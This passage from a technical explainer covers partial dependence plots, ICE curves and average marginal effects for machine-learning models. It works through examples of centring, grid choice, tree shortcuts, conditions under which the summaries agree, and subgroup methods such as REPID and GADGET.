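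Friedman says that partial dependence completely describes how the prediction varies with x in both cases. In the multiplicative case, this holds only if the average of h(z) is not zero. If the average is zero, the curve is flat whatever the shape of g. This happens in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, where the part of the outcome that involves x₂ is x₂ multiplied by either 5 or −5, and these factors average to zero.

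Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. A logistic regression without interactions adds up its terms in log-odds, so its partial dependence in log-odds is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. The predicted probability is not a sum or product of separate terms, so its partial dependence curve bends in a way that depends on the other features in the dataset. A partial dependence plot for a yes-or-no outcome therefore needs a label stating its scale.

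Real models are rarely exactly additive or multiplicative. To find out how close a model comes, Friedman suggests calculating the partial dependence on x and the partial dependence on all the other features together, then checking how well their sum or product reproduces the model's predictions over the training data. If neither correlates well with the predictions, the curve for x leaves out something important.

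### Centring the curves

The height of the curve includes a constant contributed by the other features, so plots often shift the curve towards zero. Wettenstein and colleagues subtract the mean prediction for the data. This mean is 150 for the three houses, so the centred values are −50 below 80 square metres and 16.7 above. Friedman instead centres his income plots so that their average height over the data is zero. For the houses, the uncentred curve has an average height of 144.4 at the three observed areas, so the centred values become −44.4 and 22.2. The jump is 66.7 with both methods.

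Software packages also differ in the height at which they draw the curve. Grömping notes that the R package ALEPlot puts partial dependence curves near zero, while ICEbox leaves them at the average height of the ICE curves. Readers can compare two points on the same curve, but the heights of curves from different packages may not be comparable.

To centre ICE curves, Goldstein and colleagues instead choose a reference value a, usually the smallest or largest observed value of x, and subtract each row's prediction at a from its whole curve. Every centred curve is then zero at a. At any other value b, the height of a row's centred curve is f(b, zᵢ) − f(a, zᵢ), the difference in adjusted predictions for that row.

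Goldstein and colleagues use the example of a random forest that predicts the median home value in areas around Boston. The partial dependence on the average age of the homes is nearly flat, and the uncentred ICE curves are hard to compare because they start at such different heights. The centred curves fan out, with differences of up to about 14% of the full range of home values. Colouring the curves by number of rooms shows that the predicted value tends to rise with age in areas whose homes have more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others.

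Centring can also make the average more precise. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if x has no interactions in the model, the centred curve no longer depends on which rows are averaged.

### Choosing the grid

An evenly spaced grid works badly for skewed features. If most incomes in a dataset are below 100,000 and the largest is 10 million, a grid of 20 evenly spaced values has one point at the bottom and the next above 500,000, so nearly everyone falls between the first two. Quantile grids avoid this by placing the points so that roughly equal numbers of rows fall between them. Heiß and colleagues cite earlier advice to prefer quantile grids, which also put fewer points in regions with little data. Friedman's plots have small marks along the axis at the deciles of the feature, which are useful with either kind of grid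 because they show readers where the data are.

Any grid can miss what the prediction does between its points. In the housing example, the prediction changes only at 80 square metres, but a plot that joins the points at 70 and 90 with a straight line makes it look as if each square metre adds 3.33 to the price.

A tree model's prediction can change only where x crosses a threshold that one of the trees uses for a split, so one grid point in each interval between thresholds is enough to draw the whole curve. Wettenstein and colleagues call this a full partial dependence plot. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, it needed 66 points, while a grid of 100 evenly spaced values did not reproduce the jumps exactly. They suggest using such plots to check for overfitting, since a narrow spike that a coarse grid would skip may come from a few unusual training rows.

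### Two features at once

The definition also works for two features. The analyst sets both columns to a pair of grid values, averages the predictions, and repeats this for every pair. The averages form a surface, usually drawn as a contour map or a grid of coloured squares.

Friedman applied this to a model that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals and geological setting. The surface for gallium and zirconium shows a strong interaction that two separate curves could not have shown. The prediction hardly responds to either element when the other is at its lowest level, and it responds more strongly as the other increases.

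The surface also measures the interaction, which is the surface's height minus the height we would get by adding the two features' separate effects to the mean prediction. In the housing example, setting every house's area to 90 square metres gives an average prediction of 166.7, as we saw. Giving every house a garden produces predictions of 100, 200 and 200, which also average 166.7. Each change adds 16.7 to the mean prediction of 150, so without an interaction both together would give 183.3. The tree predicts 200 for a 90-square-metre house with a garden, so the interaction is the difference of 16.7.

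Most analysts plot no more than two features at a time. *pdp*, which describes an R package for these plots, gives one to three as the typical number, but a third feature needs a separate surface for each of its values, and readers have to compare the surfaces in their heads. Each added feature also multiplies the computation. With 20 grid values per feature, a single feature needs 20 passes over the data, a pair needs 400 and a set of three needs 8,000. The 397 features in the fraud data also give 78,606 pairs to choose from. Friedman recommends looking at the features that most influence the predictions and grouping those that interact.

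### A shortcut for trees

For trees, Friedman also described a faster calculation that needs only the tree and the number of training rows that went each way at every split, not the rows themselves. To find the partial dependence at x = a, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1. At a split on x, it follows the branch that a belongs to and keeps the same weight. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight by the share of training rows that took each one. The result is the weighted average of the predictions at the ends of the branches it reaches.

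If we try this on the housing tree for an area of 90, we follow the first split to the branch for houses above 80. The next split is on the garden. Of the two training houses that reached it, one has a garden and one doesn't, so each branch gets a weight of one half. The result is (150 + 200)/2 = 175, but the direct method gave 166.7.

The shortcut can give different curves for two trees with identical predictions. We can rebuild the tree to split on the garden first and area second without changing the prediction for any house. One house in three has a garden, so the weights are now 1/3 and 2/3, and the shortcut gives 200/3 + 2 × 150/3 = 166.7.

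This happens because area and garden are correlated in the data. The first tree uses the share of large houses that have a garden, a half, while partial dependence uses the share of all houses, a third. *Partial Dependence Trees*, a worked example in Python, also finds that the two methods give different answers and identifies the shortcut's answer as the conditional average. That is true of the 175, the average prediction for the two houses that are actually larger than 80 square metres. But on the second tree the shortcut gives the partial dependence, so when features are correlated, the meaning of its answer depends on the order of the splits.

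A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) construct an example with 2,500 rows and two trees that make identical predictions. The shortcut gives a partial dependence of 5 for one tree and −0.5 for the other, while the direct method gives −0.5 for both. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap remains as the number of rows grows without limit.

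One version of SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features, uses the same approximation. In the example by Liu and colleagues, it assigns the first feature 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, when the correct value is 1.5. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) says that this version is nevertheless the most widely used because it is efficient.

Many people use the shortcut without choosing it. According to scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the library uses the shortcut by default for tree models that support it and the direct method for all other models. An analyst who compares a boosted-tree model with a neural network may therefore be comparing curves calculated in different ways. The two methods should usually give similar results but will probably disagree when features are correlated, according to the guide.

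With the shortcut, the rows that the analyst supplies also affect only the grid, and the averages always reflect the training data. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.inspection.partial dependence*, the shortcut can't produce ICE curves, and for a classifier it returns the model's raw score, such as log-odds, even if the analyst wanted probabilities. Setting the method to "brute" selects the direct calculation.

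### Exact curves at lower cost

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on boosted-tree models trained on 96 benchmark datasets. They measured the importance of each feature and interaction by the average size of its contribution to the predictions. For the leading contributions, the shortcut's figures differed from the exact ones by more than 30% in 33 datasets. The exact method's figures were off by that much in 9 datasets when it used only 100 rows, and in 18 when it used 50. So even a small sample of rows was usually a better way to save time than the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the curves from 100 and 200 rows to check that the sample is large enough.

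The discrepancy can also change the interpretation. In a model of who earns more than $50,000 a year, the exact calculation shows that the interaction between age and family role slightly raises the prediction for husbands of prime working age and is close to zero or slightly negative for wives, while the shortcut gives zero for both.

Liu and colleagues also developed an exact method for trees, called FastPD. A tree assigns one prediction cⱼ to each final group j, and a row belongs to the group if its features are all within certain bounds. The direct average can therefore be rewritten as

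PD(a) = Σⱼ cⱼ × (1 if a is within group j's bounds for x, otherwise 0) × (share of all rows whose other features are within group j's bounds).

For the houses at an area of 90, this is 150 × 2/3 + 200 × 1/3 = 166.7. The shares don't depend on a, so the algorithm calculates them once and reuses them for every grid value. The work then grows with the sum of the number of grid values and the number of rows, rather than with their product. On 8,000 rows with seven features, the algorithm took 1.26 seconds to calculate the partial dependence for every combination of features at every row, compared with 13,722 seconds (almost four hours) for the direct method.

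WOODELF++ is faster still. Wettenstein and colleagues ran all three exact methods on the fraud data, using 100 trees with at most six levels of splits:

| Task | Direct method in scikit-learn | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| All features, 100 grid values | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| All pairs, 5 grid values per feature | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

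The shortcut took 3.3 seconds for the first of these tasks, so it now saves about 11 seconds but may give a wrong curve. This comparison is for shallow trees. Part of the computation in both new methods at least doubles with each extra level of splits, so they are less attractive for random forests with very deep trees. Neither method applies to neural networks. An analyst could train a tree model to imitate the network and use FastPD on that model, but Liu and colleagues warn that this adds another layer of approximation. Running the direct method on a sample of rows is simpler, and any error then comes from the sample, not from a second model.

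## When the summaries agree and when they differ

Average marginal effects, differences in adjusted predictions and partial dependence all come from the same prediction function, so algebra can show when they must give the same number. Neither an interaction nor a strong correlation between features is enough alone to make them differ.

### Steps along the curves

A forward marginal effect moves a row from its observed value xᵢ to xᵢ + h, and both predictions lie on the row's ICE curve, which plots its prediction against x:

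f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ) = ICEᵢ(xᵢ + h) − ICEᵢ(xᵢ).

Scholbeck and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it follows directly from the two definitions and holds for any model.

The difference in adjusted predictions, averaged over the data, has a similar relation to partial dependence. An average of differences is the difference of the averages, so

(1/n) Σᵢ [f(b, zᵢ) − f(a, zᵢ)] = PD(b) − PD(a).

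This also holds for any model if both calculations use the same rows and the curve comes from the direct method or an exact equivalent. Anyone with such a curve can read the difference from it.

The average marginal effect is harder to show on the plot because each row starts at its own value of x and moves h to the right along its own ICE curve. The effect is the mean of the resulting changes in prediction. For a partial dependence difference, every row moves from the same a to the same b.

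The house-price tree in the previous section shows how much the two summaries can differ. It first splits at 80 square metres, and the three houses have areas of 60, 90 and 120. Adding 30 square metres to each house raises the prediction for the smallest from 100 to 150 and leaves the other two predictions unchanged, so the average marginal effect is 16.7. The partial dependence curve rises by 66.7 between 60 and 90 square metres and is flat between 90 and 120.

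### Straight lines

Suppose that f is linear in x, so that the prediction is a straight line in x for any fixed values of the other features:

f(x, z) = α(z) + β(z)x.

The intercept α and the slope β can depend on z in any way, so the model can contain interactions. A step of h then changes row i's prediction by the same amount wherever it starts:

f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ) = hβ(zᵢ) = f(a + h, zᵢ) − f(a, zᵢ) for every a.

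Averaging over the rows gives the average marginal effect on the left and a partial dependence difference on the right:

average marginal effect = h × (1/n) Σᵢ β(zᵢ) = PD(a + h) − PD(a).

The correlation between x and z makes no difference, because xᵢ has already dropped out before we average.

Scholbeck and colleagues state this result, but their published proof contains a wrong step. It equates f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) with f(x + h, zᵢ) for a common value x, but these predictions can differ even when f is linear. For example, if f = 2x and h = 1, the prediction after the step is 4 for a row that starts at x = 1 and 8 for a row that starts at x = 3. Linearity makes the changes in prediction equal (both are 2), which is all the repaired proof above requires.

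Their theorem also covers moving several features at once, but the equality then requires that the model contain no products of the features that move together. For example, f = x₁x₂ is linear in each feature separately, but raising both by 1 changes the prediction by x₁ + x₂ + 1, which depends on the starting point. The model can still contain products of a moving feature with features that stay fixed.

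The mean forward marginal effect and the partial dependence can agree even when a feature's effect is entirely an interaction and the features are perfectly correlated. An example is the prediction function f = xz on four rows with (x, z) = (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). With a step of 1, the forward marginal effects of x are equal to z, so they are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.5. The partial dependence at x = a is 1.5a, which also rises by 1.5 with each step.

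In Grömping's linear model with an interaction, from the previous section, the partial dependence on x₂ has a slope of 0.5, so the average marginal effect of x₂ per unit is also 0.5. Grömping shows that when the features follow a joint normal distribution, a regression that wrongly leaves out the product term also has a coefficient of 0.5 on x₂. An analyst could therefore find that all three numbers agree and still miss the interaction.

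*fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023), which describes the R package of that name, states that the average marginal effect corresponds to a partial dependence difference only if f is linear in the feature. This is right if the equality has to hold for every dataset, starting point and step size. In a dataset with one row, partial dependence is that row's ICE curve, so every step of a given size must change the prediction by the same amount. A continuous curve with that property is a straight line. For a particular dataset, some step on a bent curve may match the average marginal effect, but the analyst would have to know that effect already to find the step.

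The condition applies to the trained model, which may not be straight even if its training data came from a straight-line relationship. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, generated 100,000 rows in which the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise and the two features have a correlation of about −0.985. They trained a neural network that explained 91.1% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 91.2% for a perfect model. The correct partial dependence curves are straight lines, but the network's were slightly bent. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the bend to predictions at feature combinations far from the data.

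Trees and forests fail the condition whenever their predictions depend on x, because a function made of flat pieces can't be a sloping line. A logistic regression whose formula is linear in x satisfies the condition on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale.

Both sides of the equality must also be computed on the same rows. The fmeffects package can drop rows that a step would move outside the range of the training data. In an example from Löwe and colleagues, which uses 731 days of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., raising the temperature by 5 degrees drops 48 days. The average over the remaining 683 days could differ from the change in partial dependence over all 731, even if the model were linear in temperature.

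### Curves without interactions

When the prediction is curved in x, the size of a step depends on where it starts. For f = x² + z and the same four rows, a step of 1 from x changes the prediction by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, so the forward marginal effects are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The partial dependence is a² + 1.5, and its steps from 0, 1, 2 and 3 are the same size. The difference between adjusted predictions is therefore 3 from x = 1 to x = 2 and 7 from x = 3 to x = 4, while the average of the four steps is 4.

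This works for any model without interactions between x and the other features. If f = g(x) + k(z), then k(zᵢ) cancels from every difference, and both the forward marginal effect of row i and the partial dependence step from xᵢ are g(xᵢ + h) − g(xᵢ). The average marginal effect is therefore equal to

(1/n) Σᵢ [PD(xᵢ + h) − PD(xᵢ)],

the data-weighted mean of the partial dependence steps, which takes one step for each row, starting at that row's value of x.

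The average depends on how the values of x are weighted. If the four rows had x = 0, 0, 0 and 3, the average marginal effect would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 7)/4 = 2.5, while averaging the steps over an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 3 would still give 4. A single step from the mean of x doesn't always equal the average marginal effect either. The two are equal for f = x², but for f = x³ and the original rows, the average marginal effect is 16, while the step from the mean of 1.5 gives 12.25.

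### The covariance gap

Now suppose the curvature in x depends on z, as in f = x²z. Increasing x by 1 changes the prediction by (2x + 1)z. The next table gives this change for every combination of starting x and z, including combinations that don't appear in the data.

| | From x = 0 | From x = 1 | From x = 2 | From x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z = 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
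| z = 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| z = 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| Partial dependence step (mean) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The four actual rows lie on the diagonal, with changes of 0, 3, 10 and 21, so the average marginal effect is 8.5. Each partial dependence step is the mean of a column, so the mean of the four steps equals the mean of all 16 cells, which is 6.

The summaries differ because they average over different distributions. Partial dependence uses the marginal distribution of the other features, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes, while the average marginal effect uses the joint distribution, which pairs each x with its observed z. In this dataset, high values of x occur with high values of z, so the rows that start on the steep part of the curve also have the largest multipliers.

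For f = x²z and a step of 1, we can write the gap exactly:

mean of (2x + 1)z − mean of (2x + 1) × mean of z = 2 × covariance of x and z.

The covariance is 3.5 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, so the gap is 2.5. This covariance divides by the number of rows, 4, but many programs divide by n − 1 and would report 1.67. More generally, if the change in the prediction is a product u(x)v(z), the gap is the covariance of u(x) and v(z), and if the change is a sum of such products, the gap is the sum of their covariances.

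For any model, the gap equals the covariance, over all the cells of a table like this one, between the change in a cell and the ratio of that cell's frequency in the data to its frequency if x and z were independent. In the example, this ratio is 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If x and z are independent, the ratio is 1 in every cell, so the gap is zero however curved the function is and however strong its interactions are. In a finite sample, features that are independent in the population usually have a small correlation by chance, so the summaries agree only approximately.

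The average of 8.5 is the average change in the prediction when x rises by 1 from its observed value in every row. The average of 6 is the change we would expect from the same increase if we first shuffled the x column at random. The partial dependence step of 7.5 is the average change when x goes from 2 to 3 in every row.

Partial dependence can't show the gap, because it doesn't depend on which x is paired with which z. If we reverse the pairing, so that the rows are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), the curve is still 1.5a² and its mean step is still 6, but the average marginal effect falls from 8.5 to 3.5. The curve has the shape of x², as expected for a multiplicative model, but that isn't enough to calculate the average marginal effect.

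The average marginal effect can be nonzero even when the partial dependence curve is flat. If we subtract 1.5 from every z in the original four rows, z averages zero and the partial dependence of f = x²z on x is zero everywhere. The average marginal effect of x is 2.5, which comes entirely from the covariance between x and z.

It takes more than curvature, an interaction and a correlation to produce a gap, however. Liu, Chen and colleagues work out the partial dependence of x₁² + x₁x₂, which has all three when the features are correlated. In our notation, a step of 1 changes x² + xz by (2x + 1) + z. The change is a sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on z, so the pairing doesn't affect its average. For the original four rows, both the average marginal effect and the mean partial dependence step are 5.5. The general condition for a zero gap at every step size, whatever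 the pairing, is that the model has the form

f(x, z) = g(x) + β(z)x + k(z).

The summaries agree in straight-line models and in models without interactions. They can differ only if an interaction changes the curvature in x, not just the slope.

Tree models often have such interactions, because a jump is a sharp kind of curvature. In the housing example, adding 30 square metres to sizes of 60, 90 and 120 changes the partial dependence by 66.7, 0 and 0, with a mean of 22.2. The average marginal effect is smaller, at 16.7, because the only house that crosses the threshold has no garden and so gains 50. The house that would gain 100 is already above the threshold.

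### Slopes instead of steps

The same relations hold for derivatives if f is smooth. Liu, Chen and colleagues write partial dependence as a running total of average slopes:

PD(a) = constant + ∫ E[∂f/∂x at (t, z)] dt,

where t runs from some lower limit up to a and the expectation is over all rows' values of z. The slope of the curve at a is therefore the mean of the derivatives after we set every row's x to a. The average derivative instead takes each row's derivative at its own x.

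For f = x²z and the original four rows, the derivative 2xz averages 7 and the slope of the partial dependence, 3a, averages 4.5, so the gap is again 2.5. Using steps of 1 instead of derivatives raises both averages by 1.5, to 8.5 and 6, because the curve gets steeper along each step. Comparing an average derivative of 7 with a mean partial dependence step of 6 therefore mixes two differences, 2.5 and 1.5, that partly cancel.

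An accumulated local effects curve is built from the model's slopes among rows near each value of x. The curve's slope, averaged over the data, exactly equals the average derivative.

The integral fails for trees because it leaves out the jumps in their partial dependence curves. The relations between steps don't require smoothness, so they are the ones to use for forests and boosted trees.

### Switching categories

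For a categorical feature, the summaries can also differ because they average over different rows. Suppose x is 1 for houses with solar panels and 0 for the rest, z is the area of roof that gets sun, and a model predicts the yearly saving on electricity as f = xz. Suppose also that the houses with the sunniest roofs already have panels.

| House | Panels (x) | Sunny area (z) | Prediction as observed | Set to 0 | Set to 1 |
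|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | | 1.25 | 0 | 1.5 |

Setting the panel variable to 1 for all four houses, and then to 0, changes the average prediction by 1.5. This is both the difference in adjusted predictions and the difference between the two partial dependence bars. It compares a street where every house has panels with the same street where none does.

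If we switch only the houses without panels, the changes are 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5, a third of the first number. This average is the relevant one for someone selling panels to those houses.

Comparing the groups as observed gives 2.5 for houses with panels and 0 for those without. The difference of 2.5 is the gap between the model's predictions for the two existing groups, without changing any house.

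In this example, 2.5 is also the average amount that houses C and D would lose without their panels. That is a coincidence, because the model predicts zero for every house without panels. In general,

observed difference = average effect among rows with x = 1 + difference in f(0, z) between the two groups.

If the model were xz + z, the groups' average predictions would be 5 and 0.5, a difference of 4.5. Of this, 2.5 would be the effect of panels on the houses that have them and 2 would come from their sunnier roofs. The other two answers would still be 1.5 and 0.5.

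These numbers differ because the equality for linear functions requires the same step for every row. Any function of a 0/1 feature is linear in it, since two points always lie on a straight line, but the step can still vary between rows. The average over everybody weights each group's effect by its size, so it is half of 0.5 plus half of 2.5, or 1.5. If z had the same distribution in both groups, as randomisation would ensure on average, all three numbers would agree.

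The fmeffects package calculates a different average from the one Scholbeck and colleagues define. Under their definition, houses C and D have effects of zero because they already have panels, and the average over all four houses is 0.25. The package leaves these two houses out, which gives 0.5. The current manual, Löwe and Scholbeck's *Model-Agnostic Interpretations with Forward Marginal Effects*, confirms that it calculates effects only for rows outside the chosen category. Löwe and colleagues explain that the aim is to describe the effect of changing a feature, and that including days that were already rainy would obscure the effect of switching to rain. This is sensible, but each category's average then covers a different set of rows.

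In a random forest for bike rentals, switching the 365 days of 2011 to 2012 raises predicted rentals by 1,791 a day on average, and switching the 366 days of 2012 to 2011 lowers them by 1,899. The average of these two changes, weighted by number of days, is 1,845. This equals the difference between the average prediction with every day set to 2012 and the average with every day set to 2011.

The choice matters more when one category is rare. Turning the 21 public holidays into ordinary days adds 196 predicted rentals a day, while turning the other 710 days into holidays removes only 133. The average over everybody is 135, which almost entirely reflects the ordinary days. (The data also have a separate column for working days, which doesn't change when the holiday column does, so none of these numbers is the full effect of a holiday.)

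With three or more categories, switching to one of them mixes several starting points. The forest predicts 803 fewer rentals on average when dry days switch to rain, but some of those days were clear and others misty. We can still recover the partial dependence differences, because rows already in category c contribute nothing to the change from the observed predictions:

PD(c) − mean observed prediction = share of rows outside c × average effect of switching them to c.

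For rain this is 710/731 × (−803) = −780. Switching the 268 days that weren't clear to clear adds an average of 386 rentals, so for clear weather it is 268/731 × 386 = 141. Setting every day to rain instead of clear weather therefore lowers the average prediction by 921, which is more than 803.

### Conditions and results

The table assumes that all calculations use the same rows. "Mean step" is the data-weighted mean of the partial dependence steps.

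| Condition or calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Any model, one row | Forward marginal effect = difference between two points on the row's ICE curve |
| Any model, every row set to a and then to b | Average difference in adjusted predictions = PD(b) − PD(a) |
| f linear in x, with or without interactions and correlation | Average marginal effect = PD(a + h) − PD(a) for every a |
| f curved in x, no interactions with x | Average marginal effect = mean step, but individual steps vary |
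| x independent of z, any f | Average marginal effect = mean step (approximately, in a sample) |
| Curvature in x depends on z, and x and z are dependent | Average marginal effect = mean step + a covariance term, which is usually not zero |
| Categorical x, only rows outside c switched to c | Average effect = (PD(c) − mean observed prediction) / share of rows switched |
| 0/1 feature, groups compared as observed | Difference = effect among rows with x = 1 + difference between the groups in f(0, z) |

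## What an average conceals

Suppose a model's prediction function is f = xz, where z is +1 for half the rows and −1 for the other half. Raising x by 1 raises the prediction by 1 where z is +1 and lowers it by 1 where z is −1, so the average marginal effect is zero. The partial dependence at x = a is a times the mean of z, which is zero, so the curve is flat. A model that ignored x would give the same two results.

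Positive and negative effects probably rarely cancel exactly, but partial cancellation is harder to notice. Suppose each unit of x raises the prediction by 1 in 70% of the rows and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The average marginal effect is then 0.4, and the partial dependence curve rises by 0.4 per unit of x. Both summaries would be the same if every row had an effect of 0.4, although no row does.

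Effects can also cancel because the prediction is curved. If f = x² and the values of x are spread evenly around zero, the average slope is zero because the negative slopes on the left cancel the positive slopes on the right. Plotting the partial dependence curve reveals the problem, since the curve is a clear U. The plot doesn't help with f = xz, where the effects cancel at every value of x.

### Wines with more and less alcohol

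Scholbeck and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a model of 4,898 Portuguese white wines. They trained a support vector machine, which can fit smooth curved surfaces, to predict tasters' scores on a scale of 1 to 10 from measurements such as pH and alcohol content. They then raised each wine's pH by 0.3, about a quarter of the range in the data, and excluded wines that fell outside the region covered by the training data.

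The average change in the predicted score was close to zero. But a decision tree used to divide the wines into two groups with different effects split them at 11.4% alcohol. The average effect was +0.12 for wines up to that strength and −0.39 for stronger wines. These would average exactly zero if about three quarters of the wines were in the lower-alcohol group.

The tree made the same split in all 500 random samples, each containing 63.2% of the data. Scholbeck and colleagues don't say whether they also retrained the support vector machine each time. If they didn't, the result shows only that the split is stable for one trained model. They point out that Goldstein and colleagues had found a similar interaction with a small neural network, so the interaction is probably not specific to their model.

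Other features in the model show the same pattern. The average effect of alcohol was only about 0.06, although its effect on some individual wines was large. Changing pH, alcohol and potassium sulphate together also had a negligible average effect, but the individual effects formed several separate clusters.

### Reading the ICE curves

The simplest check is to draw the ICE curves behind the partial dependence curve. For f = xz, they are rising and falling lines that cross at x = 0. Parallel curves, however far apart, mean that x has no interactions. Curves that fan out show an interaction even if they never cross. Crossing curves show that the ranking of the rows by prediction changes with x, but the curves that cross could still both be rising. Effects cancel only where some curves rise and others fall.

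Slopes are hard to judge by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot the derivative of each ICE curve. If x has no interactions, these derivatives all lie on a single line. Underneath, they plot the standard deviation of the derivatives at each value of x, which shows where the effects differ most. In their random forest for Boston house values, the derivatives with respect to the age of the homes are all close to zero when the age value is below about 60. Above that, some are positive and others negative, so the nearly flat average is misleading there.

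Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, point out that ICE curves don't show exactly which features interact with x, or how strongly. Colouring the curves by a second feature checks for only one possible interaction at a time. With thousands of rows, the curves also overlap too much to tell apart.

### Grouping rows by their effects

The wine study used what Scholbeck and colleagues call conditional average marginal effects. These are average marginal effects within a group G of n_G rows:

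(1/n_G) Σ_{i in G} [f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)].

An analyst could choose the groups in advance, but a decision tree can also find them:

1. Choose a step h and calculate the forward marginal effect for every row.
2. Train a regression tree that predicts these effects from the features.
3. Average the effects within each of the tree's final groups.

A standard regression tree chooses each split to minimise the sum of squared differences between the effects and their group means. Suppose f = xz and we have four rows, two with z = +1 and two with z = −1. Increasing x by 1 gives effects of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their mean is zero, and the squared differences from it add up to 4. Splitting on z reduces this sum to zero.

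For the wines, Scholbeck and colleagues instead used a conditional inference tree, which looks for statistically significant splits with a permutation test. They wanted groups that were large, stable and uniform, but more uniform groups are usually smaller.

Different effects in two groups don't prove an interaction. Each row starts from its own value of x, so the tree may split on x itself. In one simulation, x is the only feature, and the function is a straight line below zero and a wave above it. The tree divides the x axis into intervals with different average effects. The groups also depend on the step size h, so the tree might divide the wines differently for a pH step of 0.1 than for a step of 0.3.

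### Splitting until the curves run parallel

REPID, short for "regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection", groups whole ICE curves instead of single effects. It first subtracts each curve's own mean over the grid, so that only the shape is left. Then it tries every possible split on every feature other than x, and chooses the one that makes the curves in each group most similar. For a group G, it measures their differences by

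R(G) = Σₖ Σ_{i in G} [cᵢ(aₖ) − c̄(aₖ)]²,

where cᵢ(aₖ) is the height of row i's centred curve at grid value aₖ and c̄(aₖ) is the average height in the group. The best split minimises the sum of R for the two new groups. REPID then splits those groups in the same way, until the improvement becomes too small or the groups reach a minimum size.

On a grid of −1, 0 and 1, the curves for the four rows of f = xz are (−1, 0, 1) when z = +1 and (1, 0, −1) when z = −1. Their average is zero at every grid value, so each row adds 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 to R, for a total of 8. After a split on z, the curves within each group are identical, so R is zero.

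Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions with x. Centring removes everything that doesn't involve x, and subtracting the group average removes the part of x's effect that all rows share. For f = x², R is therefore zero and REPID makes no split, whereas a tree based on forward marginal effects would split on x.

In the simulated data used to demonstrate the method, the slope of the outcome with respect to x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. The four slopes are about equally common, so their average is about 4, a slope that no row has. For a random forest trained on 500 of these rows, the first split reduced R by 83.5%, and splitting both groups again brought the total reduction to 97.5%.

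In a model of diabetes among 332 Pima women, the partial dependence on skin-fold thickness was almost flat. REPID split the women by blood glucose and number of pregnancies, which revealed different patterns. For women with high glucose, the predicted risk rises and then falls with thickness. For women with lower glucose and at most five pregnancies, it falls slightly and then rises. But the splits removed only 49% of the differences between individual women's curves, so the averages within these groups still conceal a lot of variation.

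REPID usually gives different groups for each feature of interest, which makes it hard to describe several features at once. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, therefore introduce GADGET, which looks for a single set of groups. It calculates R separately for each feature in a chosen set S and minimises the total,

Σ_{j in S} [Rⱼ(left group) + Rⱼ(right group)].

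REPID is the special case of GADGET in which S contains one feature and all the others are candidates for splitting. GADGET can also replace the ICE curves with the local slopes used to build an accumulated local effects curve, or with SHAP values.

One of their applications was a support vector machine that predicts whether COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants, rates a person's risk of violent reoffending as high. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET divided the 3,373 defendants into four groups by age and number of prior crimes. The racial difference was small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger ones with many. It was larger for people over 32 with more prior crimes and for people under 32 with fewer. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this. (The model imitates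 the COMPAS ratings, so the result doesn't show how COMPAS itself works.)

ICE curves can also differ because a flexible model has fitted noise. To check for this, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and recalculate R, typically 100 or 200 times. They keep a feature only if its original R is larger than about 95% of the values from shuffled data. In a simulation where no feature had any effect, this procedure wrongly flagged each feature about 5% of the time. For a spam filter with 57 features, 12 were left to examine after they removed features whose ICE curves were very similar and then applied this check.

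Splitting works best when the effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. Suppose that f = xz and z is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every value of z gives a different slope, so no finite number of groups makes the curves within each group parallel. Splitting z into k groups of equal width leaves 1/k² of the original R. Two groups remove 75% and four remove 94%, but it takes ten to remove 99%.

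*GRANITE* (2026) mentions this difficulty with continuous interactions in existing methods, including REPID and GADGET. Its method can keep interactions between pairs of features and split the data only to remove interactions among three or more. In an example with 2,000 rows, one split is enough, and the functions in the two groups are −x₁ + 0.7x₁x₄ and x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂. This approach produces fewer groups, but readers have to interpret a product in each.

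### Are the groups stable?

All these methods use decision trees, which are unstable. A slightly different sample can change the first split, and every later split depends on it. An analyst might report a threshold of 11.4% alcohol when a tree fitted to another sample would have split at a different threshold or on a different feature.

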